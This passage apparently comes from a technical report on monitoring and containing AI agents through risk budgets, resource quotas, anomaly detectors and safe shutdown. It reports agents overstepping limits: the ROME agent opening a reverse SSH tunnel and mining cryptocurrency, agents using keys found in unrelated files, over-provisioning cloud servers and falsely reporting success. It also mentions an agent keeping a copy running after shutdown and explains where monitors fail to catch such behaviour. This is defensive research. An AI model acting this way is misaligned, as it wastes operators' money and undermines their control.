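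For example, an operator might accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe per task and count 0.2% against that limit for each permission to deploy. Two hundred subagents could then work on copies of the program, and up to five could deploy their results. If the monitor instead counted 0.2% for every subagent when it started, the task could use only five subagents in total. Wang proves that counting risk at the point of action never rules out a plan that counting it at the start would permit, provided that the amounts counted and the other limits are the same.

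The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th permission leads to a catastrophe, and let aᵢ be the charge for it. The monitor requires that

P(Hᵢ | everything known before approval) ≤ aᵢ, and that a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ,

where δ is the whole budget. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any catastrophe is at most δ. The tree may have any shape, and the failures may be linked. A parent may also pass part of the harm budget to its subagents, as long as it divides the balance and does not copy it.

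The difficult condition is "everything known before approval". Wang gives an example in which half of all requests are harmless and half have a risk of 2r. A monitor that assigns every request a risk of r is right on average. But if the parent handles the harmless requests itself and passes on only the risky ones, every request that reaches the monitor has a risk of 2r. With r = 0.1%, a 1% budget would allow ten permissions whose risks add up to 2%.

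Wang also applies the branching arithmetic to permissions. If each agent with permission to act starts an average of m subagents, and each of those receives permission with probability s, then each agent with permission starts an average of R = m·s others with permission. If R is below 1, the expected total number of agents with permission is 1/(1 − R). With 10 subagents each and a 5% chance of permission, R is 0.5 and the expected total is only 2, so a wide search need not give many agents the power to do damage.

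The value of R also determines how much it helps to make each agent safer. The table applies Wang's formulas, assuming that agents fail independently, that the number of authorised subagents follows a Poisson distribution, and that no budget or depth limit stops the tree:

| R | Chance of a catastrophe if each agent's risk is 1 in 10,000 | If each agent's risk is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
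| 1 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 18% |

When each agent delegates to fewer than one new agent on average, making every agent a hundred times safer makes the whole tree of agents a hundred times safer. When the average is exactly one, the tree becomes only ten times safer. Above one, the improvement almost disappears, because some trees grow forever, and even a small risk from each agent eventually leads to a catastrophe in those trees.

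Wang supports the proposal with proofs and simulations, but states that the simulations do not estimate how safe deployed agents are. The guarantee fails if an agent can cause the catastrophe from inside the sandbox, as the coding agent at PocketOS did when it deleted production data with a token from an unrelated file.

A content-blind monitor could keep the account, since that requires only addition, but something else has to supply the charges. Wang warns that a score from a trained monitor isn't enough by itself. An operator could use past experience to set a fixed charge for each kind of permission, which would turn the scheme into a quota that counts dangerous actions more heavily. Justifying a charge of even 0.2% would take about 1,500 uses without a failure, the number needed to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.2%. Those uses would also have to resemble the requests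 that agents choose to make in future.

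## Quotas on machines, processes and network access

An agent can acquire servers, disks and access keys as well as subagents. In a resource grab, it takes far more of these than its task needs. A monitor can't measure how much the task needs, so it has to compare what the agent holds with an allowance set beforehand.

Let gᵢ be the task's allowance for resource i, and hᵢ(t) the amount held at time t by the agent and everything it has started. A resource grab has happened if, for any resource,

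hᵢ(t) > gᵢ.

The resources can be machines, running processes, gigabytes of storage, access keys or network connections. For keys and connections, the allowance is a list, and anything not on it counts as a grab.

An agent can return machines, unlike tokens, so an agent limited to five servers at a time could keep releasing them and renting five more. An operator therefore needs a quota on what the agent holds at one time and a separate budget for its total use.

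### Five servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) recounts the incident from the viewpoint of a participant other than the agent's operator.

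InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent whose operator had given it a deadline and full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The agent concluded that it needed five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. It planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case a server failed. It then repeatedly applied its template, a file that lists the machines to create, which duplicated the whole set. A day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30, and it later reduced the charge to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

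Some participants also misled the agent for fun and tried out traps that waste a language model's effort, so they may have caused part of the cost.

The operator had given the agent access to everything, so strictly speaking the agent did not exceed its allowance. If the operator had allowed it only one small server, its first request would have counted as a resource grab.

### Firewall alerts during the training of ROME

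*Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, an Alibaba model trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. During this work, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a misconfigured firewall or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. According to the model's logs, the agent started the calls that led to the traffic.

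The team describes two of these actions in more detail. The agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an external address. Such a tunnel lets someone outside a protected network send commands into it, and firewall rules for incoming connections don't stop it because the connection starts from inside. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had assigned to training. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks.

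The team attributes the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning. Its account of the incident leaves out how many episodes were involved, how much computing power the mining used and who controlled the external address.

Network traffic revealed the mining. A quota on machines would not have revealed it, because the agent was already allowed to use the processors, which are normally busy during training. The team could match the alerts to episodes by time alone, but it had to read the logs to establish what the agent had done.

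### Mistakes and motives

The DN42 agent took too many resources in trying to do its task, a problem an operator might fix with clearer instructions. The ROME agent's mining did nothing for its task, so it calls for an investigation of the model and its training.

An agent that maintains a website might rent a server in another country as a backup for the site, or to keep a copy of itself running after the operator shuts it down. The two requests can have the same size, cost and timing, so a content-blind monitor can't reliably tell them apart.

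A thief can produce the same records. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month until AWS charged it $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had copied access keys from one of its servers and used them to query Claude models through AWS. The agency had used the same keys for a chatbot experiment, so a monitor that identified users by their keys would have attributed the attackers' queries to the agency.

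The monitor can hold any request above the quota until a person approves it. This first response suits a mistake, a theft or an agent pursuing its own ends, so it doesn't depend on identifying the motive. The person reviewing the request does need to know the reason for it, and has to look beyond the metadata to find out.

A list of the resources an agent holds also helps after a mistake. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested, and he was unsure what else it had changed.

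### What enforces each limit

Some mechanisms block a request, while others only report it:

| Mechanism | What it counts or checks | Who applies it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and memory limits | Running processes, memory in use | Operating system | Prevents |
| Cloud service quota | Resources held in an account | Cloud provider | Prevents |
| Cloud policy | Type of resource requested | Cloud provider, on the customer's instructions | Prevents |
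| Activity alert | Requests to create resources | Customer, using the provider's log | Reports within minutes |
| Billing alert | Recorded cost | Cloud provider | Reports up to a day late |
| Destination list | Address of each connection | Firewall or gateway | Prevents |
| Traffic limit | Bytes, connections or different destinations | Operating system, firewall or gateway | Prevents further traffic at the limit |
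| Expiring credential | Time since issue | Service that accepts the credential | Prevents new requests after expiry |
| Decoy credential | Any attempt to use it | Whoever planted it | Reports |

### Process and memory limits

A fork bomb is a program that keeps starting copies of itself. If every copy starts another in each round, the number of processes doubles and would pass a million after 20 rounds. Long before that, the computer runs out of memory or reaches its maximum number of processes, and the user may be unable to start a program to stop it. An agent could write a fork bomb by accident, for example as a script that calls itself.

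Linux can limit the number of processes that belong to one user. A limit of 200 would halt the growth in the eighth round. The existing copies would keep trying to start more and could still occupy the processor, so the operator should limit processor time as well.

If the agent runs under a developer's own account, it shares the per-user limit with the developer's other programs. A fork bomb could then prevent the developer from opening a new window. Linux control groups avoid this problem. The operator puts the agent in a group, and every program the agent starts joins the same group, including background programs that outlast the command that launched them.

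A group can also have a memory limit for all its processes together. Without one, 100 processes that each stay within a 1 GB limit could use 100 GB in total. When a group reaches its memory limit and the operating system cannot free enough memory, the system kills one or more of the group's processes, which may end a legitimate job before it finishes.

These limits apply to one machine. An agent that runs out of memory there may try to rent a larger machine elsewhere.

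### Cloud quotas, policies and alerts

Cloud providers limit how much of each resource an account can hold. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) cites AWS's quota on virtual processors in servers rented on demand. A quota of 64 would have allowed the DN42 agent's first 48-processor server and blocked the second. But many AWS quotas apply separately in each region, so an agent with access to ten regions could still have rented ten of these servers.

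Customers can ask AWS to raise a quota through its API, so a quota isn't a fixed barrier if the agent has permission to send that request. DevToCash describes an agent that monitors quotas and can make only one direct change to AWS, which is to request an increase. The request requires approval and is subject to a hard cap. The DN42 agent had full access, so no such restriction applied to it.

A customer can also set a service control policy, which forbids certain requests throughout an account. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends using one to block expensive servers. He says an agent that can rent only small ones "caps its own damage", but this is true only if something also limits how many it can rent. Hundreds of small servers can cost as much as a few large ones, and the DN42 agent created duplicates by accident.

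Alerts based on activity logs can arrive much sooner than alerts based on billing data. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records a request to start a server within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in billing data. AWS's budget tool relies on that data, so even automatic actions triggered by a budget come late. The DN42 bill averaged $272 an hour. At that rate, stopping the agent after 15 minutes would have limited the loss to about $68.

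Around 1 December 2026, AWS announced budgets for AI spending and cost estimates for individual agents, according to Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*. The estimates can help an operator see which agent spent the money, but they don't block anything by themselves.

### Destinations and traffic volume

A destination list names the addresses an agent may contact, and a firewall or gateway blocks all others. Such a list would have blocked the ROME agent's tunnel, unless it included the external address. Destination lists work well for a model in training, which usually needs few outside connections. One would have been less useful for the DN42 agent, whose task was to contact as many addresses on the network as possible. That agent also needed access to AWS, and an agent that is allowed to reach a cloud provider can get around the list by renting a server there and making further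 connections from it.

*Agent libOS*, the design for agent software described earlier, restricts network destinations in its own tools. The operator registers remote services in advance, and the agent can select one by name but can't supply a new address. The runtime also counts the bytes in each request and response.

A traffic limit catches activity that sends a lot of data. At 20 gigabits per second, the DN42 agent would have reached a 100 GB limit in 40 seconds. Cryptocurrency mining usually sends only short messages to a coordinating server, so a traffic limit would probably miss it. A slow scan also sends little data, but it contacts many addresses, so the number of different destinations is a better measure.

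### Credentials that expire

The DN42 agent said its AWS key would expire the following week, which was too late to prevent a loss that took only a day. At the average rate, a week of access could have cost about $46,000, compared with $272 for an hour.

Expiry stops an agent from renting more servers, but servers it has already rented keep running and costing money. Each server therefore needs its own shutdown time, which applies unless somebody postpones it.

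SANS, a security training organisation, describes a tool that replaces long-lived cloud keys with workload identity, in which a program proves its identity to the provider and receives temporary access. A thief who copies a temporary credential can use it only briefly. If the host runtime renews the credential automatically, expiry doesn't limit a runaway agent, but a monitor can cut off access by refusing the next renewal. *Agent libOS* can also restrict a permission to a fixed number of uses, and a subagent can receive only the permissions its parent passes on.

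SANS also recommends decoy credentials, which give no access but raise an alert when used. The agent at PocketOS and the Codex session that ran up an API bill both used real keys they had found in files unrelated to their tasks. A decoy among those files might have revealed, before any damage, that the agent was trying to gain access outside its allowance. SANS's claim that any use of a decoy is an unambiguous sign of compromise is too strong for agents, since neither of these two appears to have been under an attacker's control.

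### Charging every ancestor

An agent could evade a quota by passing work to subagents if each subagent's use were counted separately. *Agent libOS* prevents this by counting each use against the agent responsible and all its ancestors. It tracks model queries, tool calls, bytes read and written, and the processor time of programs that agents start, among other resources.

Before an action, the runtime can run a preflight check, which rejects any request larger than the remaining budget but reserves nothing. It then reserves part of the budget, as it would with money, so that parallel agents can't claim the same amount. Once it has measured the actual use, it adjusts the budget to match.

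In this invented example, a subagent's subagent reserves 40 seconds of processor time and uses 25:

| Agent | Budget | Left before | Left after reservation | Left after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 600 s | 100 s | 60 s | 75 s |
| Subagent | 200 s | 80 s | 40 s | 55 s |
| Subagent's subagent | 100 s | 70 s | 30 s | 45 s |

If the main agent had only 35 seconds left, the runtime would reject the request, even though the other two had enough. The main agent's budget therefore caps the whole tree, even if the subagents' budgets add up to more.

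Accounting can also fail after an action has taken effect. For example, an agent may upload a file, and the runtime may crash before recording the result. Correcting the accounts won't undo the upload. *Agent libOS* therefore saves the reservation and a record of the intended action in a single database transaction before the action starts. After a restart, the runtime finds the unfinished record. If the upload may have started, the runtime marks its outcome as unknown and does not repeat it automatically, since that could upload the file twice. It may request a receipt from the receiving service if the operator has set this up. As with an unclear model call, it may count the full reservation as used, so the accounts can overstate use. A supervised task with an unknown outcome stops until a person deals with it.

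The evaluation mostly tests permissions and recovery. In 33 scripted tasks, the full system performed all 119 permitted actions and no unauthorised ones. A simple wrapper that passed tool calls straight through performed 29 actions, 20 of them unauthorised. Without the rule that narrows a subagent's permissions, one of 120 actions was unauthorised. No test removed the budgets, so the results don't show how much the budgets contribute.

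The system also passed tests of six possible crash points. In another test, it restarted with 100,000 recorded actions and resolved all 1,000 unfinished ones. With a real model, it completed all 12 runs safely and successfully, across software maintenance, web browsing, research and data analysis. Twelve runs are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a system that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing them all. The evaluation does not measure how much the accounting slows an agent down.

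Like other host runtimes, *Agent libOS* runs as an ordinary program, so it can't control what a program started from the shell does. The paper recommends containers or virtual machines for operators who need stronger isolation. The operating system can then enforce limits from outside the agent's runtime on processes, memory and connections.

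## Statistical detection from metadata

A statistical detector learns from the records of past runs and flags new runs that differ from them, whereas an operator has to choose a quota or spending cap in advance. The detector can therefore catch a run that is unusual but within every limit. For example, an operator may allow 100 calls and 50 emails per run because some jobs need many calls and others send many emails. A run in which 45 of the first 50 calls send email stays within both limits but may be unlike any earlier run.

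### Learning from normal runs

A simple detector takes several measurements of each past run, such as the number of calls and the cost. It computes the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ of each measurement, then gives a new run with measurements xᵢ the score

((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

and flags the run if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that past runs made 60 calls on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and cost $2, with a standard deviation of $0.50. A run with 100 calls that costs $3 scores 2² + 2² = 8. A run with 100 calls that costs $1 also scores 8, although it is much stranger, because more calls normally cost more. Better methods take such relationships into account. If the operator also has labelled examples of bad runs, a program can learn to separate the two groups directly, but it may then miss kinds of failure that the examples do not include.

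In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied this idea to system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. They listed every short sequence of calls that a program made in normal use, ignoring the arguments, and counted the sequences in a new run that were not on the list. If a program normally opens a file, reads it twice and closes it, the sequences of three are open–read–read and read–read–close. A run that opens a file, reads it, sends data and closes the file contains two new sequences. The method detected several known attacks on a mail program.

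An agent may solve the same task in several ways, whereas a mail program does much the same thing every day. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs by the commands they used, the files they opened and the machines they contacted. A similarity of 1 means that two runs used the same resources in the same proportions. With one recent model, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, while sets that mixed runs of two different tasks averaged 0.30. The tasks were therefore distinguishable, but normal runs of the same task still differed a lot.

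This variety makes it hard to choose a threshold. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors, including one based on sequences of system calls, on attacks that corrupt an agent's own memory, instructions or settings. Detectors that caught most of the attacks also flagged much legitimate activity, and more selective ones caught only some.

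Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Tool-call traffic with and without the text

Zavrak measured how much worse a detector performs without the text of tool calls. The main dataset has 80 tasks, such as managing calendars, files and databases. Eight models produced its 605 normal sessions, and one model produced all 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker altered both the arguments and the results of tool calls in 82% of the attacks, only the results in 11%, and only the arguments in 7%.

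The metadata version of the detector received only tool names, argument hashes and response lengths. The content version received sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Zavrak trained neural networks on labelled sessions from 70% of the tasks, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. For comparison, Zavrak also divided the sessions at random, so that the same task could appear in both training and testing. One type of network gave these AUROC scores:

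| Information | Tested on new tasks | Random division |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The random division made metadata look far more useful than it was. Each task tends to use its own set of tools, so a detector can identify a task from its training data and label new sessions by whether that task's sessions were usually attacks. The lower figure is the relevant one for an operator whose agents receive new tasks, but it is uncertain because the metadata scores had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across three repetitions.

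Other methods scored higher using the content, up to 0.975 on new tasks. The best of these ignored the order of the calls, which suggests that most of the evidence was in the text. In one test, however, a content detector caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 37% of those that altered arguments alone. On a second dataset, where a typical session had two or three calls, no content detector exceeded 0.784.

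These results have little bearing on runaway loops or resource grabs. The attacks replaced one piece of text with another, which doesn't necessarily change the amount of activity. The metadata also left out times, costs and the links between agents. The number of calls was largely missing too, because the networks summarised each session by the average and maximum of its features. A session with 10,000 identical calls would therefore have looked almost the same as one with ten. The poor score shows that these three fields reveal little about altered text. A detector given call counts and costs could do much better on a loop.

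### Hijacked agents

An attacker who takes control of an agent may make it use different tools, which changes the metadata. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki studied this in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), using 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. In the attacks, instructions hidden in a tool's output redirected the agent. One content-blind detector used the number of calls to each tool and ten other measurements, including session length, tool variety and result size. Its AUROC was 0.879.

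The detectors' scores fell slightly on new tasks and much more with new tools. When fewer than about half of the calls used tools familiar from training, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so the best one could become the worst. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this.

The detectors did worse when moved to another dataset. None of those trained on the synthetic sessions beat chance on recorded runs of five commercial models, scoring 0.47 to 0.52. One of them had reached 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues both trained and tested it on those recorded runs. Operators therefore can't assume that a detector with a good published score will work on other agents. They have to test it on their own runs, and again whenever the tools change. The attackers in this study also didn't try to make their sessions look normal.

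A detector can instead measure activity at the operating-system level, including that of scripts the agent starts. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions covering 17 types of attack, including some that exhaust resources. From the system calls they derived 57 measurements, such as the rate of each kind of call and the number of different files and network addresses, but not their names. These measurements distinguished attacked sessions from normal ones, and adding information from the agent's tools and conversation generally improved the result. However, typical normal and malicious sessions had matching values and differed in roughly the top tenth of values, so a detector of this kind depends on attacks that produce extreme numbers.

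### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also fail silently, by stopping before the task is done and replying as if nothing were wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 660 runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. They compared several ways of finding the failures:

| Method | AUROC |
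|---|---|
| The model's internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Search for repeated cycles | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Comparison of the text with successful runs | 0.551 |
| Judgement by a language model | 0.433 |

Here, counting steps worked better than reading the text. Success depended on the final state of a database, so a successful conversation could end with the same polite words as a failed one. The best method used values from inside the agent's neural network, which operators usually can't get from a commercial provider.

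How well transcript length predicts failure depends on the type of work. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, giving transcript length an AUROC of 0.740. Failed retail runs were slightly shorter, and the AUROC fell to 0.456. A detector that treats long runs as suspicious would be useful for the airline runs but slightly worse than chance for the retail runs, so it needs a separate baseline for each type of work.

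Detectors can score much higher when failure is defined by a pattern in the metadata. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used 16 features of each run, mostly tokens, times and the sequence of calls, along with some information from the prompts. A detector trained on labelled runs of a stock market assistant was 98% accurate, and one trained only on normal runs was 96% accurate. However, the labels counted a run as abnormal if any agent or tool appeared in it more than once, so a run in which an agent used the same tool to read two files would be abnormal. The number of tool calls was among the most important features, so the detectors had partly relearned the labelling rule. They found cycles and errors easily but mostly missed short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything.

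A wrong value in an otherwise normal call is even harder to detect from metadata. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested a monitor that makes no model calls. Its error-counting check fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with one wrong argument, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather request, and on 3.5% of the same tasks without the wrong argument.

A useless monitor can look effective, because any monitor that stops runs will prevent some wrong answers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* therefore compares the monitor with stopping the same number of runs at random. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o mini, the monitor stopped 186. Without the monitor, the model had answered 100 of those wrongly, fewer than the roughly 130 expected from a random choice of 186 tasks.

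Some attacks consist of individually harmless steps, such as one agent querying a database, another compressing the result and a third uploading it. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model to find such sequences in activity logs. The model flagged 9 of 15 malicious logs and 10 of 15 harmless ones. Del Rosario attributes the false alerts to training data that consisted mostly of attacks. One of the flagged harmless logs showed an agent querying a database, making a PDF report and emailing it. This sequence would be even harder to distinguish from the attack above with a content-blind monitor, which lacks the details that the model could read.

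### Fixed rules on system calls

AgentSpy records the system calls and network traffic of an agent and of every program the agent starts, then checks them against fixed rules. The rules forbid, for example, reading private keys, changing files outside the agent's folder and contacting unlisted machines. The rules depend on file paths and host names, so AgentSpy is not content-blind, although it doesn't interpret any text.

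Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy with malicious scripts hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions and programs that an agent can use. They ran five types of attack five times each, and did another 25 runs in which no instruction told the agent to run the script. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 attack runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It caught every case of data theft, data destruction, denial of service and malware, and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour.

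All four missed attacks were backdoors. The script added an attacker's server to the settings of a code repository in the agent's own folder, which the agent was allowed to change. Nothing had yet been sent to that server, so no rule applied. The other four types of attack crossed a boundary that ordinary tasks rarely need to cross, so fixed rules could detect them without a model of normal behaviour.

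### False alerts when failures are rare

Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs a day and ten of those runs are bad. A detector that catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would produce nine true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

In general, if a share π of runs is bad, the detector catches a share d of those and flags a share f of the good ones, the share of alerts that are correct, known as the precision, is

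πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For rare failures, lowering the false alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few bad runs:

| Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | about 100 |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | about 100 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | about 1 |

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common failures are. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that their detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879, would produce 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. If only 0.1% were, the same error rates would give about 250. They also reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of detectors. Where the test data contained both normal and bad runs, between 16% and 86% of the runs were bad, a far higher share than most operators are likely to have.

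The best detector in Naagarajan and Streif's study has the same problem. When its threshold is set to flag 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alerts are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail.

Small tests can't show that false alerts are rare enough. AgentSpy had no false alerts in 32 runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, which would mean about 900 false alerts a day in the example above. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 normal runs without a false alert.

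### Stopping a run or reviewing it

If the detector in the example stopped every run it flagged, it would interrupt about 100 legitimate runs a day to stop nine bad ones. If each false trip cost $40, as assumed earlier for spending caps, these interruptions would cost about $4,000 a day, or about $444 for each bad run stopped. That could be worthwhile to prevent losses like the ledger agent's $50,000, but not to stop an agent that wastes a few dollars.

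To stop a run, a monitor must also decide before the run ends. Zavrak, Abbasi and colleagues, and King and colleagues all tested detectors on completed sessions, so their scores don't measure how early a detector could act. Checking repeatedly during a run also adds false alarms. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 checks per run would interrupt 39% of good runs. The real figure would be lower because checks on the same run are not independent, but operators should still measure false alarms per run rather than per check.

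An operator can reserve automatic stopping for extreme values. A runaway loop may make a hundred times as many calls as any normal run, so a very high threshold can catch it with few false alarms. Less extreme scores are more useful for ranking runs for human review. Reviewing all 109 daily alerts at ten minutes each would take 18 hours of staff time, but the operator can start with the highest scores and review only as many runs as the staff can handle.

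*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that reviewing the 10% of runs with the highest scores caught 72% of the runs in which an agent had wrongly reported success. Half of the reviewed runs were false alarms. This detector read the text. The figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes, so reviewers would have to check many more runs to find each failure if failures were rarer. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend ranking runs for review, and they advise operators to keep the alerts in the audit trail, since someone could otherwise use a detector to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

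A content-reading monitor can do the first round of review. In the example, it would read only 109 of the 10,000 runs, which avoids most of the cost of reading them all. If it caught 90% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, about eight true alerts and one false one would remain. In practice, the errors are likely to overlap, because a legitimate run unusual enough to trigger the first detector may also look suspicious to the second.

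## Stopping an agent without causing new damage

Stopping an agent can do harm when the alarm is false, but even a justified stop can do harm if it interrupts the agent between two actions that belong together. The Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor can measure the relevant state, the designers know which states the system can recover from, and the fallback is safe to start from any of those states. Software agents meet these conditions for only some tasks.

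### The three conditions for software agents

Suppose a coding agent works on a copy of a version-controlled project in a sandbox without network access, and the operator has another copy outside the sandbox. The host runtime can measure the state at any moment by hashing the files. The agent cannot affect the outside copy, so every state is recoverable, and the fallback is to end the agent's processes. The monitor can therefore trip at any time without a safety margin. This is no longer true if the agent can write to the shared project or use the network.

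Suppose an agent sends a payment request and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The host runtime's records don't show whether the payment went through. Retrying may pay the supplier twice, and giving up may leave the supplier unpaid.

After an agent sends an email, the system's state is clear, but the email can't be recalled. The monitor therefore has to act just before the agent sends it, or the mail system has to hold messages for a few minutes.

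In a live migration, an agent moves a running service from one server to another. Stopping the agent partway through is not safe, even though recovery is usually possible. If the agent has shut down the old server but not yet started the new one, customers have no service until somebody finishes or reverses the move.

| Task | Can the monitor measure the state? | Is recovery possible? | Is stopping safe? |
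|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in a sandbox | Yes | From every state | Yes |
| Payment without a reply | Only by asking the payment service | Sometimes, through a refund | Not until someone has checked the outcome |
| Sent email | Yes | No | It only prevents further emails |
| Live migration | Usually | Yes, by finishing or reversing | No |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, points out that payments and messages often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own the systems they affect. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classing every action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions. A content-blind monitor could use these labels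 if each tool had one, but a shell tool can't have a single label because it can perform all three kinds of action.

### What each fallback needs

Most fallbacks work only if someone has prepared for them:

| Fallback | What must exist beforehand | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | A way to end every process the agent started and withdraw its credentials | Leaves joint actions half done |
| Pause | Saved agent state, and locks and timeouts that tolerate a delay | The surroundings change in the meantime |
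| Finish the current transaction | Markers for where each transaction starts and ends, and a reserve of time and money | The transaction may itself be the harm |
| Drop to read-only | Separate tools or credentials for reading and writing | Reading still costs money and can expose data |
| Roll back | Earlier copies or an undo action for each step, out of the agent's reach | Some effects have no undo |
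| Hand over to a person | Someone on call, with access and a list of what the agent has done | Damage may continue until the person responds |
| Hand over to a fixed script | A script tested from every state in which the agent might stop | The agent stops in a state nobody tested |

The monitor must trip before the agent reaches its spending cap, so that enough money remains to finish the current transaction. If the cap is $100 and the agent may need $3 to complete its current step safely, the monitor must trip at $97. The monitor can follow the markers for the start and end of a transaction without reading anything in between.

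The fixed script comes closest to a Simplex fallback because a programmer can test it thoroughly. A second language model used to clean up after the agent would be as hard to verify as the agent itself.

### Moving records between two databases

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from database A to database B by copying each record to B and then deleting it from A. The monitor kills the agent after it has copied record 6,201 but before it has deleted the original. B now holds 6,201 records and A holds 3,800, so one customer is in both. If the agent had deleted each record before writing it to B, a stop between those two steps for record 6,201 would have left 6,200 records in B, 3,799 in A, and one customer in neither.

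A content-blind monitor can detect a single duplicate or a single loss by counting, because the total would be 10,001 or 9,999 instead of 10,000. It would miss one duplicate and one loss together, because the total would still be 10,000.

Restarting the agent may make matters worse. If it copies record 6,201 again and B gives every new entry a fresh number, the customer ends up with two entries in B.

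A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An ordinary transaction covers only one database. To cover two, developers can use a two-phase commit, in which a coordinator has each database prepare its change and tells them to commit only after both are ready. If the coordinator crashes between the two phases, the databases keep the record locked until it restarts. The coordinator should therefore run outside the agent's process, so that the monitor won't kill it when it stops the agent.

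The alternative is to use idempotent operations, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times:

```
while A still holds records:
    take a record r from A and note its version number v
    write r to B under r's own ID, replacing any earlier copy
    wait until B confirms the write
    delete r from A only if its version is still v
```

The script never deletes a record until B has confirmed a copy, so every record is always in at least one database. Repeating the write replaces the copy rather than adding another. If a customer changes an address between the copy and the deletion, the version number no longer matches, so the record stays in A and the script copies the new version on a later pass. Customers' changes to a record must go to A until the script deletes it there.

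| Design | After the stop | What the fallback does |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, then delete | One record in both databases | Finds and removes the duplicate |
| Delete, then write | One record in neither | Restores it from a backup |
| Two-phase commit for each record | Each record in one database, once the coordinator has settled the last one | Nothing |
| Idempotent steps | Perhaps one record in both | Runs the same script again |

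If the steps are idempotent, the monitor can kill the agent at any point and let the script finish the move. Restoring both databases from copies made before the move would also leave them consistent, but it would erase every change customers made since.

If the agent also emails each customer about the move, running that step again would send a second email. Many services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model generates its request afresh on each attempt, so a key derived from the original request may not match. The host runtime should build the key from the task instead, for example "move notice, customer 6201".

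### Rolling back

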